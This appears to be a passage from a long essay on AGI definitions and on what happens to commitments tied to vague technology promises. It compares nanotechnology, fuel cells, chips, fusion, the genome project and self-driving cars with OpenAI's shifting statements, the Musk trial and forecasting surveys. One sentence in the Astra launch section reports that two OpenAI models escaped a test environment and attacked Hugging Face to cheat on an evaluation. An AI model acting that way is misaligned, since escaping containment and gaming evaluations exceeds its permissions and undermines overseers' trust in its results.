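The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. It required the new national programme to ensure that researchers considered ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Congress also ordered two one-time studies from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. One was to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. The other was to assess the need for standards or guidelines on subjects including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and defensive technologies.

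The wording of the feasibility study mattered because self-assembly differs from what Drexler proposed. In self-assembly, molecules settle into a structure by themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice. Drexler's machines would put molecules where a designer wanted them. A post on Foresight's website, 2012Rocky's *omission in the 21st century nanotechnology research and deveopment act*, relayed the complaint that the act had left out molecular manufacturing and so missed the chance to study its potential benefits and dangers.

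The council replied in *A Matter of Size* (2006), after the June 2005 deadline for the first review. It found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, and factories already used it to make membranes and medical sensors. The committee also considered a broader question that Congress hadn't asked, whether manufacturing systems could build complex things with molecular precision. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

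According to the National Research Council's summary, the committee's work on responsible development concentrated on environmental, health and safety research. The summary recommends more research on the effects of nanomaterials and doesn't mention self-replicating machines. This priority was defensible because there was already some evidence that nanomaterials could harm laboratory animals, and nobody could build a self-replicating machine. But as a result, a duty that named an extreme danger led mostly to advice about ordinary ones.

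The council carried out these duties, and nobody had to repeal or renegotiate them. It concluded that it was too early to judge feasibility. One-time studies of technologies that don't exist yet often end that way, and Congress had made no provision for a second study when the evidence improved. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) records that the act's funding authorisations ended with fiscal year 2008 and that bills to renew them failed in three Congresses.

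### Fuel cells and hydrogen

Fuel cells, which produce electricity from hydrogen and oxygen, attracted great excitement around 2000. Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard's *What happens after a hype?* (2010) compares press coverage of stationary fuel cells, which supply heat and power to buildings, with the work that companies and research programmes were doing. The coverage rose steeply and then turned to disappointment, but development work didn't collapse. People had lost faith in particular products and launch dates, though they still expected fuel cells to be useful eventually and thought that society needed cleaner energy.

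Van Lente, Spitters and Peine reached a related conclusion in 2013 after comparing the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. They found that the pattern of hype varied greatly between fields, and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depended on how its specific and general expectations interacted. Belsunces Gonçalves summarises the argument as saying that a broad promise interests more kinds of people and lets them rebrand or change direction after a failure, while recovery is harder in a field with one narrow application.

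This is plausible, though partly true by definition. No number of bad fuel cells could disprove the idea that society needs clean energy, so that idea was bound to outlast a promised launch date. When a general promise survives, it helps the people working in the field, but it doesn't bring the promised result closer.

It matters whether a duty depends on a vague promise or a precise one. If a company will take precautions once a technology "transforms society", it may never have to take them, because nobody can say when that has happened. If the precautions depend on a particular product, they may lapse when the company cancels that product.

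California's 1990 rule on clean cars set precise targets for the technology of the day, but the prospect of better technology helped to weaken them. The state's Air Resources Board told the largest carmakers that 2% of the cars they sold there would have to be zero-emission in 1998, rising to 10% in 2003. Carmakers objected that batteries weren't good enough, and in 1996 the board dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. In 2003, after further changes and a lawsuit, it let carmakers meet the strictest part of the rule by producing about 250 fuel-cell vehicles between them by 2008.

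This supports the prediction that parties renegotiate a duty before it binds, and shows that exact numbers don't prevent such renegotiation. The numbers did make the change easy to see, since anyone could compare 10% of sales with a few hundred cars. The board tightened its rules again in 2012, when batteries had improved. It could do so because it, rather than the carmakers, controlled the rules. A company that loosens its own safety policy faces no such outside pressure to restore it.

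### Earlier booms in AI

AI went through two booms before anyone spoke of AGI. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis by Galanos (2023), dates them to 1960–1975 and 1980–1990. It draws on documents from both booms and the quieter years between them, and on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, held mainly between 2017 and 2019.

AI's founders wanted to build machines that could think. Galanos finds that their funders mostly wanted something useful to industry or the military, and that over the decades AI shrank from a scientific vision to a set of practical applications. This happened partly because researchers had exaggerated what they could deliver in the short term, and partly because of academic rivalries and international competition. Much the same happened to molecular manufacturing. In both cases, a grand goal attracted supporters whose needs then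 replaced it.

In AI, the grand goal came back under a new name, AGI. The futurists of nanotechnology had also tried renaming their goal. Peterson complained in 1998 that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding", and expected Foresight to keep moving to new terms, such as "molecular manufacturing". The new name didn't win the futurists a place in the national programme, whereas AGI attracted enormous investment. Progress in machine learning probably explains more of that difference than the choice of words does.

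The slumps after each AI boom are usually called "AI winters". Galanos thinks the metaphor is misleading. It treats AI as one technology, when it was a bundle of applications, many of which kept developing while general confidence was low. It also implies that the slumps will return like seasons. In Galanos's account, hype often moves from one social group to another instead of dying out. Most of the German research institutes that Hirsch-Kreinsen describes outlived the disappointment with expert systems, which is consistent with this account.

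In the interviews, the specialists said that hype could harm their work by leading people to expect or fear too much, yet many of them admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. People rarely invent such confessions, so this is better evidence than a critic's accusation. But it comes from 25 people in one country and concerns grant applications, where a small exaggeration may be normal in any science.

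Funders did sometimes apply a specific test. In 1966 a committee advising US government agencies compared machine translation with human translators and found the machines slower, less accurate and more expensive. Most American funding for the work then ended. The committee was right about the systems it examined, but their performance was a poor guide to what the field could eventually do, and machine translation is now routine. A specific test can therefore end support for a promising technology too early, which is one legitimate reason for researchers to prefer a vaguer promise.

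Neither boom seems to have produced a notable commitment to slow down or add safeguards once machines reached some level of ability. We can therefore learn from them how funders respond to vague promises, but very little about what happens to safety promises.

### Chips, fusion and the genome

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would keep doubling every year, to about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law is a rule of thumb rather than a natural law, as Granqvist and Laurila note, and it held for decades partly because companies planned around it. The American chip industry began publishing roadmaps in the early 1990s, and an international version followed. The roadmaps listed target chip dimensions for each coming year and marked the targets that nobody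 yet knew how to meet.

This is van Lente's promise–requirement cycle with numerical targets. Years before a chip factory existed, the companies making its lenses and its chemicals could work towards the same figure. A vague promise of "much better chips" would have been useless to them, because their products had to work together. So vagueness may help people cooperate when they only have to support the same cause, but people who must combine their work need a specification.

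Even so, the numbers gradually became labels. When the National Research Council reviewed the industry in 2006, the newest factories used "90-nanometre technology", meaning they could routinely make wires that narrow. The figures in later names, such as "7 nanometres" and "3 nanometres", no longer matched any particular dimension of the chip. Companies kept the shrinking numbers because customers understood them as progress. The international roadmap ended in 2016.

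Fusion research had a stricter test of success. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel to make its atoms fuse. In 1997 a National Research Council committee defined ignition at the facility as the point where the fusion energy released exceeds the laser energy delivered to the target. The facility's scientists aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012 but failed. Because the definition was already written down, they could hardly claim success, and the Department of Energy had to explain the failure to Congress.

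In August 2021, researchers at the National Ignition Facility came close to meeting the 1997 definition of ignition, which required getting more fusion energy out than the laser energy put in. They got about 1.3 megajoules out for 1.9 in. They argued that the shot had met another scientific criterion for ignition, and it may well have, but it didn't meet the 1997 definition. On 5 December 2022, they met that definition by putting in about 2 megajoules of laser energy and getting about 3 out.

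However, the facility had drawn some 300 megajoules from the grid to fire the lasers. The experiment produced about one and a half times the energy the lasers delivered, but about 1% of the electricity used to fire them. Someone hoping for a fusion power station would care about the second figure. The 1997 definition settled whether the facility had achieved ignition, but ignition wasn't what the public was waiting for. Likewise, a company could build a system that passes an exact test for AGI but is still far from what most people mean by the term, or one that fails the test but is already dangerous.

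People celebrated finishing the human genome three times. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and in June 2000 its leaders and a rival company, Celera, announced a working draft at the White House that covered roughly 90% of the genome. In April 2003 the project declared the sequence complete, by which it meant about 99% of the regions that contain most genes, with fewer than one error in 10,000 letters. A different group published the first gap-free sequence in 2022, filling in the roughly 8% of the genome that had been missing. The changing meaning of "complete" did little harm among scientists, because the project published its coverage and error rates and researchers could look up what was missing.

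The genome project also has the most encouraging record on duties. In 1996 the main sequencing centres agreed in Bermuda to release stretches of sequence longer than about 1,000 letters within 24 hours. The project's American funders also set aside 3% to 5% of their budgets for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. The data duty applied daily and the funding duty yearly, so neither depended on anyone deciding that a milestone, such as finishing the genome, had been reached.

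According to *A New Kind of (Social) Science?*, early nanotechnology policy built on this model of including social research from the start. But in the 2003 act, Congress didn't reserve a fixed share of funding for that research and only required the programme to report each year what it had spent on it. The genome model also had limits. Critics complained that its ethics programme paid for studies but had little influence over the project itself, and it gave nobody the power to stop the sequencing.

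### Self-driving cars

In 2014 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a scale of driving automation that runs from level 0 to level 5. Morris and colleagues hoped that their levels of AGI would provide a similar common language. At level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. A level 4 car doesn't need a driver to take over within its permitted conditions, and a level 5 car can drive itself wherever a person could.

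Tesla used looser names, calling its driver-assistance system "Autopilot" and, from 2016, selling an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability". Drivers had to supervise both. In California, companies testing vehicles at level 3 or above on public roads needed a permit and had to file reports on their tests. In late 2020 Tesla's lawyers told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for city streets was a level 2 system, which put it outside those rules, although the name Tesla used with customers suggested level 4 or 5. Granqvist and colleagues found the same kind of hedging among nanotechnology executives, but in Tesla's case a legal duty depended on it.

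Tesla's classification was probably correct under the standard. An SAE level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do, including what it expects of the driver. A very capable system can therefore still be level 2 if the company tells drivers to keep watching the road. Similarly, a very capable AI system might not count as "highly autonomous" under OpenAI's Charter if the company requires people to supervise it.

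The scale eventually helped. When the California department accused Tesla of misleading customers in 2022, it could point to the gap between the names and what the cars did. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving in 2024, and in December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive. That finding enforced the general duty not to mislead customers, roughly nine years after Full Self-Driving went on sale.

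### The cases compared

| Case | What people promised | Who gathered behind it | When someone made it specific | What became of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build things atom by atom | Futurists, then physical scientists, officials and companies | From 1987, by a size range much broader than the original goal | The National Research Council completed one-time studies in 2006 but couldn't predict feasibility |
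| Fuel cells | Clean power for buildings and cars | Carmakers, equipment makers and governments | In the 1990s and 2000s, through launch dates and sales quotas | California loosened its quota before it fully applied, then tightened its rules in 2012 |
| AI before 2000 | Machines that think | Researchers and their military and industrial funders | Piecemeal, as funders asked for applications | No notable duty of caution tied to a level of ability |
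| Moore's law | Regular doubling of components on a chip | Chipmakers and their suppliers | 1965, revised in 1975 | No legal duty, but suppliers worked to shared targets |
| Fusion ignition | More fusion energy out than laser energy in | Weapons scientists and Congress | 1997 | The facility missed its 2012 deadline openly and succeeded in 2022 |
| Human genome | The full human sequence | Public funders and sequencing centres | During the project, through coverage and error rates | Data release and ethics funding applied throughout |
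| Self-driving cars | Cars that need no driver | Carmakers, technology companies and investors | 2014 | Tesla's classification kept it outside California's testing rules, but the state later acted on its advertising |

The table doesn't show that precise promises work better than vague ones, because it has only seven cases, all included because their outcomes are well known. People remember Moore's law because it lasted. They seldom treat the many exact promises that failed as models of good planning. In 1997, for example, Daimler-Benz talked of making 100,000 fuel-cell vehicles a year by about 2005, which did not happen.

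The comparison is also unfair to vague promises, because people may be able to make precise ones mainly when they already understand the technology well. That understanding would then explain both the precision and the success. Moore could count the components on a chip in 1965, and geneticists knew roughly how many DNA letters they had to read. Nobody has an equally good unit for general intelligence, so AI labs may not yet be able to produce roadmaps like the chip industry's.

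The biggest gap in these cases concerns safety, since most of the duties involved money, data, pollution or advertising. Nanotechnology is the only case in which lawmakers attached a duty to a danger as extreme as those people now associate with AGI, and that duty was to commission a study. No developer in the seven cases had promised to stop at a milestone and then reached that milestone.

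## Company statements and court records: strategy and recruiting

In September 2026, while launching a new model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. OpenAI made no formal declaration. For almost two years, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been calling the term sloppy or not very useful while still using it to describe the company's goals.

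### From the Charter to the "AGI era"

In its early days OpenAI used AGI almost in place of a business plan. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) opens with an event in spring 2019 at which the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how the company would earn revenue. Altman said he had no idea, but that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make a return for investors. OpenAI had just set up its for-profit arm and had almost nothing to sell. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion later that year.

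By July 2024 OpenAI had shown employees a five-level scale for tracking progress towards AGI. Fortune (2024) listed the levels, in ascending order, as chatbots, human-level problem-solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. In an interview published on 5 January 2025, Altman said that some people would call each of these levels AGI, and that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS reported. He hoped the levels would give people something more specific to discuss.

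That same week, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The qualifier makes the two remarks compatible, though he didn't say what the traditional understanding was. OpenAI had just announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation so it could raise more capital.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". According to Sun (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*, he said this was because rapid advances had made AGI harder to define. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, offers another explanation, that GPT-5 had disappointed people and talk of AGI was raising expectations the technology couldn't meet. That may explain why Altman sounded more cautious, but he had already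 called the term sloppy seven months before GPT-5.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Goldman that OpenAI was trying to avoid regulation. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Distancing itself from the term "AGI" would help OpenAI most if laws depended on the term, but legislators can regulate a model without mentioning AGI.

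Two months later OpenAI was announcing new products and very large infrastructure deals. Asked what unified them in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman began by saying that the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its corporate conversion, he gave a more specific goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI would define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". By the end of the year he was suggesting that AGI might already have "whooshed by", in a podcast that Windows Central covered.

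OpenAI still used the word "AGI" to explain its decisions. In spring 2026 it gave up video generation, cancelling a product that people liked, and began combining its chat, coding and browsing products into one "superapp". In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman defended the bet on text models by saying that they were "going to go to AGI".

#### A personal AGI for everyone

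On 8 June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out three goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They didn't define AGI, and TechRadar pointed out that the last goal assumes everyone agrees on what AGI would look like.

Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Associated Press' *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026) valued the company at $852 billion and quoted an analyst who thought OpenAI was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. The week before, Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of companies like OpenAI. A promise of AGI for everyone could therefore appeal to future shareholders as a market of several billion customers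 and to politicians as a way of sharing the benefits.

In the Charter, the approach of the first AGI is an event that might oblige OpenAI to stop competing, whereas a personal AGI sounds more like a product that spreads from one customer to the next. Altman and Pachocki wrote that they didn't want to automate everything or replace human judgment about what matters. That may be a better goal than the Charter's, but it is harder to base a promise on, because a product that spreads gradually has no obvious moment of arrival.

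Their more precise goal was also less firm than in October. They now expected that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. This isn't necessarily a retreat, because October's statement was a target and this one was a forecast. But the forecast still leaves much undefined, even though it gives a date.

#### The Astra launch

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In a podcast released days later, Altman said "we are now, like, in the singularity", Fortune (2026) reported. The singularity is the point at which AI progress becomes too fast to foresee. In August OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, suggested that society might already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's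 Joshua Achiam*).

OpenAI was then preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. At a preview for important customers, Altman said he expected it to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026). Invention is level four of OpenAI's scale, but Altman used the looser term "AGI-like" instead of citing the level. He told Axios the same week that OpenAI's progress on safety would determine the company's pace from then on.

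Brockman went further on 3 September. When asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model", and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, as quoted by Siegler.

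OpenAI's pitch that day was fairly concrete. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman stressed the model's ability to operate a computer, for instance by filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. OpenAI opens its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, by calling the model the most intelligent and best-aligned in the world and citing test scores, without calling it AGI. An executive made the AGI claim in speech, as a personal opinion, so OpenAI can still say later that AGI has or hasn't arrived.

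The timing fits the prediction that people drop a term when using it hurts their interests, or at least the reverse, that they return to it when it no longer does. The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreements seems to have ended in April, and five months later OpenAI's president, Brockman, could talk about reaching AGI without affecting anyone's commercial rights, a connection he made himself. But Astra was also far stronger than the model before it, which gave him a new technical reason to make the claim. Specialists interviewed for Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) disputed the claim, and whether Astra qualifies depends heavily on the test.

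News coverage made the standard vaguer still. In June the Associated Press described AGI as AI that surpasses humans at "many tasks". In September Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined it as a system that could do "all economically valuable work" at least as well as people, although the Charter's word is "most". Readers of the two articles could have formed very different ideas of what Brockman was claiming.

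### What rivals call it

Amodei's description of "powerful AI" is the most detailed. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and engineering. It could work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, using the same tools as a person at a computer. It would need no body, and its developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

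This description resolves several questions that the Charter leaves open, by identifying the people the system must beat, excluding a physical body, and saying roughly how long the system must work unsupervised. "Most relevant fields" is still vague, and nobody has said how to compare a model with a Nobel laureate. But an outsider could check parts of the description separately and find, for example, that a model had the endurance but not the speed. Amodei dislikes the word AGI, but Goldman found that executives at his company still called themselves "AGI-pilled".

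Meta changed its vocabulary without adding much detail. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) notes that in January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg committed the company to building "full general intelligence" but said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. In July 2025 he published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" that would help people reach their goals, create things and be better friends. The name implies something far beyond AGI, but a useful assistant that falls well short of the best human experts could do all of that. OpenAI's "personal AGI" followed 11 months later and is about as hard to test.

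Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, adopted the term "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, shortly after a new agreement with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. He meant very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, stays within limits and often specialises in one area, such as medicine. "Humanist" describes whom the system serves and how much freedom it has, which matters for safety, but it doesn't specify how capable the system must be. The medical version is more exact because doctors already have ways to score a diagnosis.

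"Superintelligence" in its usual sense is a stricter standard than AGI, so if companies used it that way, disputes over borderline cases would probably come later. But if a company can speak of superintelligence in a single field, the word covers systems as narrow as a chess program. Morris and colleagues tried to clear up this confusion between performance and generality.

Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the ideologies of its adherents. Meta's and Microsoft's terms fit the economic part of that argument quite well. Meta, which runs consumer apps, promised something personal, and Microsoft, which sells to institutions, promised something controlled. But any company will describe its goal as something it can sell. That doesn't make the description false, and a self-interested definition can still be exact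 enough to check.

### What the Musk trial revealed about strategy

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and was its main early donor. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a business. After a three-week trial in spring 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims for that reason (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the ruling was about timing, so nobody has decided whether OpenAI strayed from its mission.

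The evidence is still useful because it includes what the founders told one another before ChatGPT existed. Much of it concerns money and computers. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how beating a professional player of the video game Dota 2 in 2017 persuaded OpenAI's leaders that they needed far more capital. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, testified that progress in AI required "a big computer" and that the victory started the discussion of a for-profit company. In a 2018 email, Musk told the others that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

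The AGI goal clearly shaped this strategy, since a lab with smaller ambitions could have managed with smaller computers. The effect of the term "AGI" on investors is less clear. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims before ChatGPT. Microsoft invested anyway, partly because it was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research. A company in that position might have funded a strong research team whatever the team called its goal.

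Microsoft and OpenAI were defendants, so Scott and the OpenAI witnesses had an interest in saying that the cost of computers, rather than personal enrichment, forced the change of structure. Musk's email is stronger evidence because it predates the dispute and comes from the other side. He and OpenAI's leaders agreed about the cost, so it was probably a real constraint, though it can't explain every term of the company's eventual structure.

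### Recruiting

Recruiting was part of the plan from the beginning. In a May 2015 email disclosed through the lawsuit, Altman asked Musk whether there should be a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought they could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field by having the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit and giving the researchers startup-like pay if it worked. A month later he proposed that the mission be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

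The founders evidently didn't think the mission alone would attract and keep staff. When OpenAI launched that December, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He believed the recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but thought a rise would show that OpenAI would look after them. The following month Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was right to share all its science for now "for recruitment purposes", but could reasonably stop as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

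Sutskever's email is the clearest case in the record of the founders treating a public commitment partly as a way to hire people. But the commitment was to openness, and he wrote nothing comparable about AGI in the email. In the same exchange, he also gave safety reasons for expecting to publish less later, and these may have been good ones.

Brockman describes safety as one of the main reasons for his own decision. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that in 2015, while working at the payments company Stripe, he ran a reading group on the long-term future of AI and concluded that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best use of his career. He also said that deep learning had drawn in his smartest friends from college, and that he wanted to start a company. A founder telling this story 11 years later will naturally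 emphasise the noblest motive, though Brockman volunteered the others too.

Merchant calls AGI "a marketing and recruitment tool", and OpenAI's office culture gives the claim some support. The head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", and Sutskever led researchers in chants of "Feel the AGI!" These stories show that staff enjoyed or at least tolerated the idea, but not whether it brought anyone to the company.

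In 2025, Meta set up a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited several OpenAI researchers for it. Altman said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million, which at least one of the recruits denied receiving. In a memo that Wired published that July, Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that OpenAI cared about building AGI in a good way, while other companies treated it as a means to something else. He also said that OpenAI's shares had much more room to rise than Meta's and that he was reviewing pay for the whole research organisation.

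Altman appealed to money even when he appealed to the mission. Some researchers left and most stayed, but because Meta offered more money, a new team and a grander goal together, we can't tell from their choices which of these mattered. Motives are also hard to separate in the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They may have thought he served the mission better than the board did, but they also owned shares that were about to become very valuable in a planned sale.

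The best public hiring figures are also inconclusive. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic did well even though its chief executive avoids the word AGI, which might suggest that the word is not a strong attraction. But Anthropic was also smaller and growing fast, and many people considered it the more careful lab. No public survey or hiring data seems to separate the attraction of the AGI goal from pay, colleagues, computing power or a company's reputation for safety. A useful survey would ask people who had offers from several labs why they chose one, soon after they decided.

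The same goal can also lead people to leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

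Concern about extinction doesn't always lead people to resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, and he hadn't left. Resignations also attract far more attention than decisions to stay. We can infer from the resignations that some employees take the companies' promises seriously enough to give up very good jobs over them, but not how many do.

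Employees could do a lot to hold labs to those promises. The public has little leverage over a lab that promises to be careful near AGI, but a lab can't easily do without its researchers, and those who joined because of safety have a reason to insist that it keep its promise. In 2023 OpenAI's staff showed that they could reverse a board decision within days, although they used that power to bring back a chief executive. If the people most concerned about safety follow Bengio's advice, a lab loses the employees most likely to hold it to its word.

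### Marketing or honest revision

The main evidence that OpenAI's statements about AGI are deliberate marketing is their timing. Its leaders played down AGI in the week of a disappointing launch, promised everybody an AGI as the company prepared to sell shares, and announced the AGI era while presenting a new product. Brockman told Stratechery that the team spends a lot of time thinking about how to present its work. He was answering a question about why OpenAI describes AI as a tool, but the company probably takes at least as much care over how it presents AGI.

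However, OpenAI announces so many products and deals that almost any remark will come close in time to one. A fair test would collect everything its leaders said about AGI over several years and check whether bold claims cluster around launches and fundraising more than expected by chance. The statements here are a poor sample for that test because they are the ones reporters found interesting.

There is also a good case that OpenAI's leaders changed their minds for honest reasons. According to The Decoder, Altman has said that "a lot of people" ten years earlier would have taken a system like GPT-4 for AGI, but now they see "a nice little chatbot". In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the Astra announcement, Brockman said that the founders had expected a moment when everyone would agree AGI had arrived, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". This is plausible because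 models became superhuman at some tasks while they were still poor at others, which is hard to describe with a single word.

People who revise a definition honestly should also become more precise as they learn, and OpenAI's record on this is mixed. The five levels and the automated researcher were real attempts to be more specific. But in June and September 2026, when OpenAI knew far more than it had in 2018, its leaders went back to using "AGI" without defining it. They could have said which of the five levels Astra had reached, even while admitting that the boundary of AGI was blurry.

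Both readings are probably partly right. A person can sincerely believe that a term has become vague and also notice when the vagueness is convenient. Statements to the press are weak evidence about which belief came first, because a sincere executive and a calculating one could use the same words. Private emails are better evidence, though the two sides in the lawsuit chose which ones to publish.

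According to a Wired report mentioned in Goldman's 2025 article, people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress would make it harder for the company to declare AGI. At the time, declaring AGI would have restricted Microsoft's access to OpenAI's later technology. If the report is right, at least some people at OpenAI understood that a clear measure of progress could limit the company's options. That is closer to evidence of deliberate ambiguity than anything Altman or Brockman said in public.

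Even the founders were unsure of one another's motives. In September 2017, during the fight over control of OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Altman they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

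## Surveys and tests: how much the definition changes the answer

Researchers can measure how much the wording of a question about AGI changes the answer. In October 2023, a team led by Katja Grace asked randomly chosen groups of AI researchers to each forecast one of two milestones that mean almost the same thing, and the groups' forecasts were 69 years apart.

### Every task or every occupation

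*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues, about 15% of those the team contacted. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. The team told both groups to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

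Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within five years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks (1,714 respondents) and in 2116 for occupations (774 respondents).

This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does, from reading scans to operating, better and more cheaply than a surgeon, they could presumably do the surgeon's job. Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, but the groups were random samples of the same population, so their dates should have been similar. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 2016 and 2022 surveys found even larger gaps, of 77 and 104 years.

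Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers diverged, and they can't tell from this survey because the questions differed in several ways at once. They told only the task group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that might be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases could easily make full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or thought about adoption despite the instructions.

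Averaging the forecasts may also have widened the gap. If 40% of respondents think full automation will practically never happen, the average probability can't reach 50% until the other 60% give it about an 83% chance on average. A few more firm sceptics can therefore push the date back by decades.

Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three years. Those who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

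Most readers see only one of these numbers. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* has the earlier date in its title, although the survey would have supported 2116 nearly as well. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and reporting a range, which gives a better idea of how little the experts agreed. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

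### What forecasters are forecasting now

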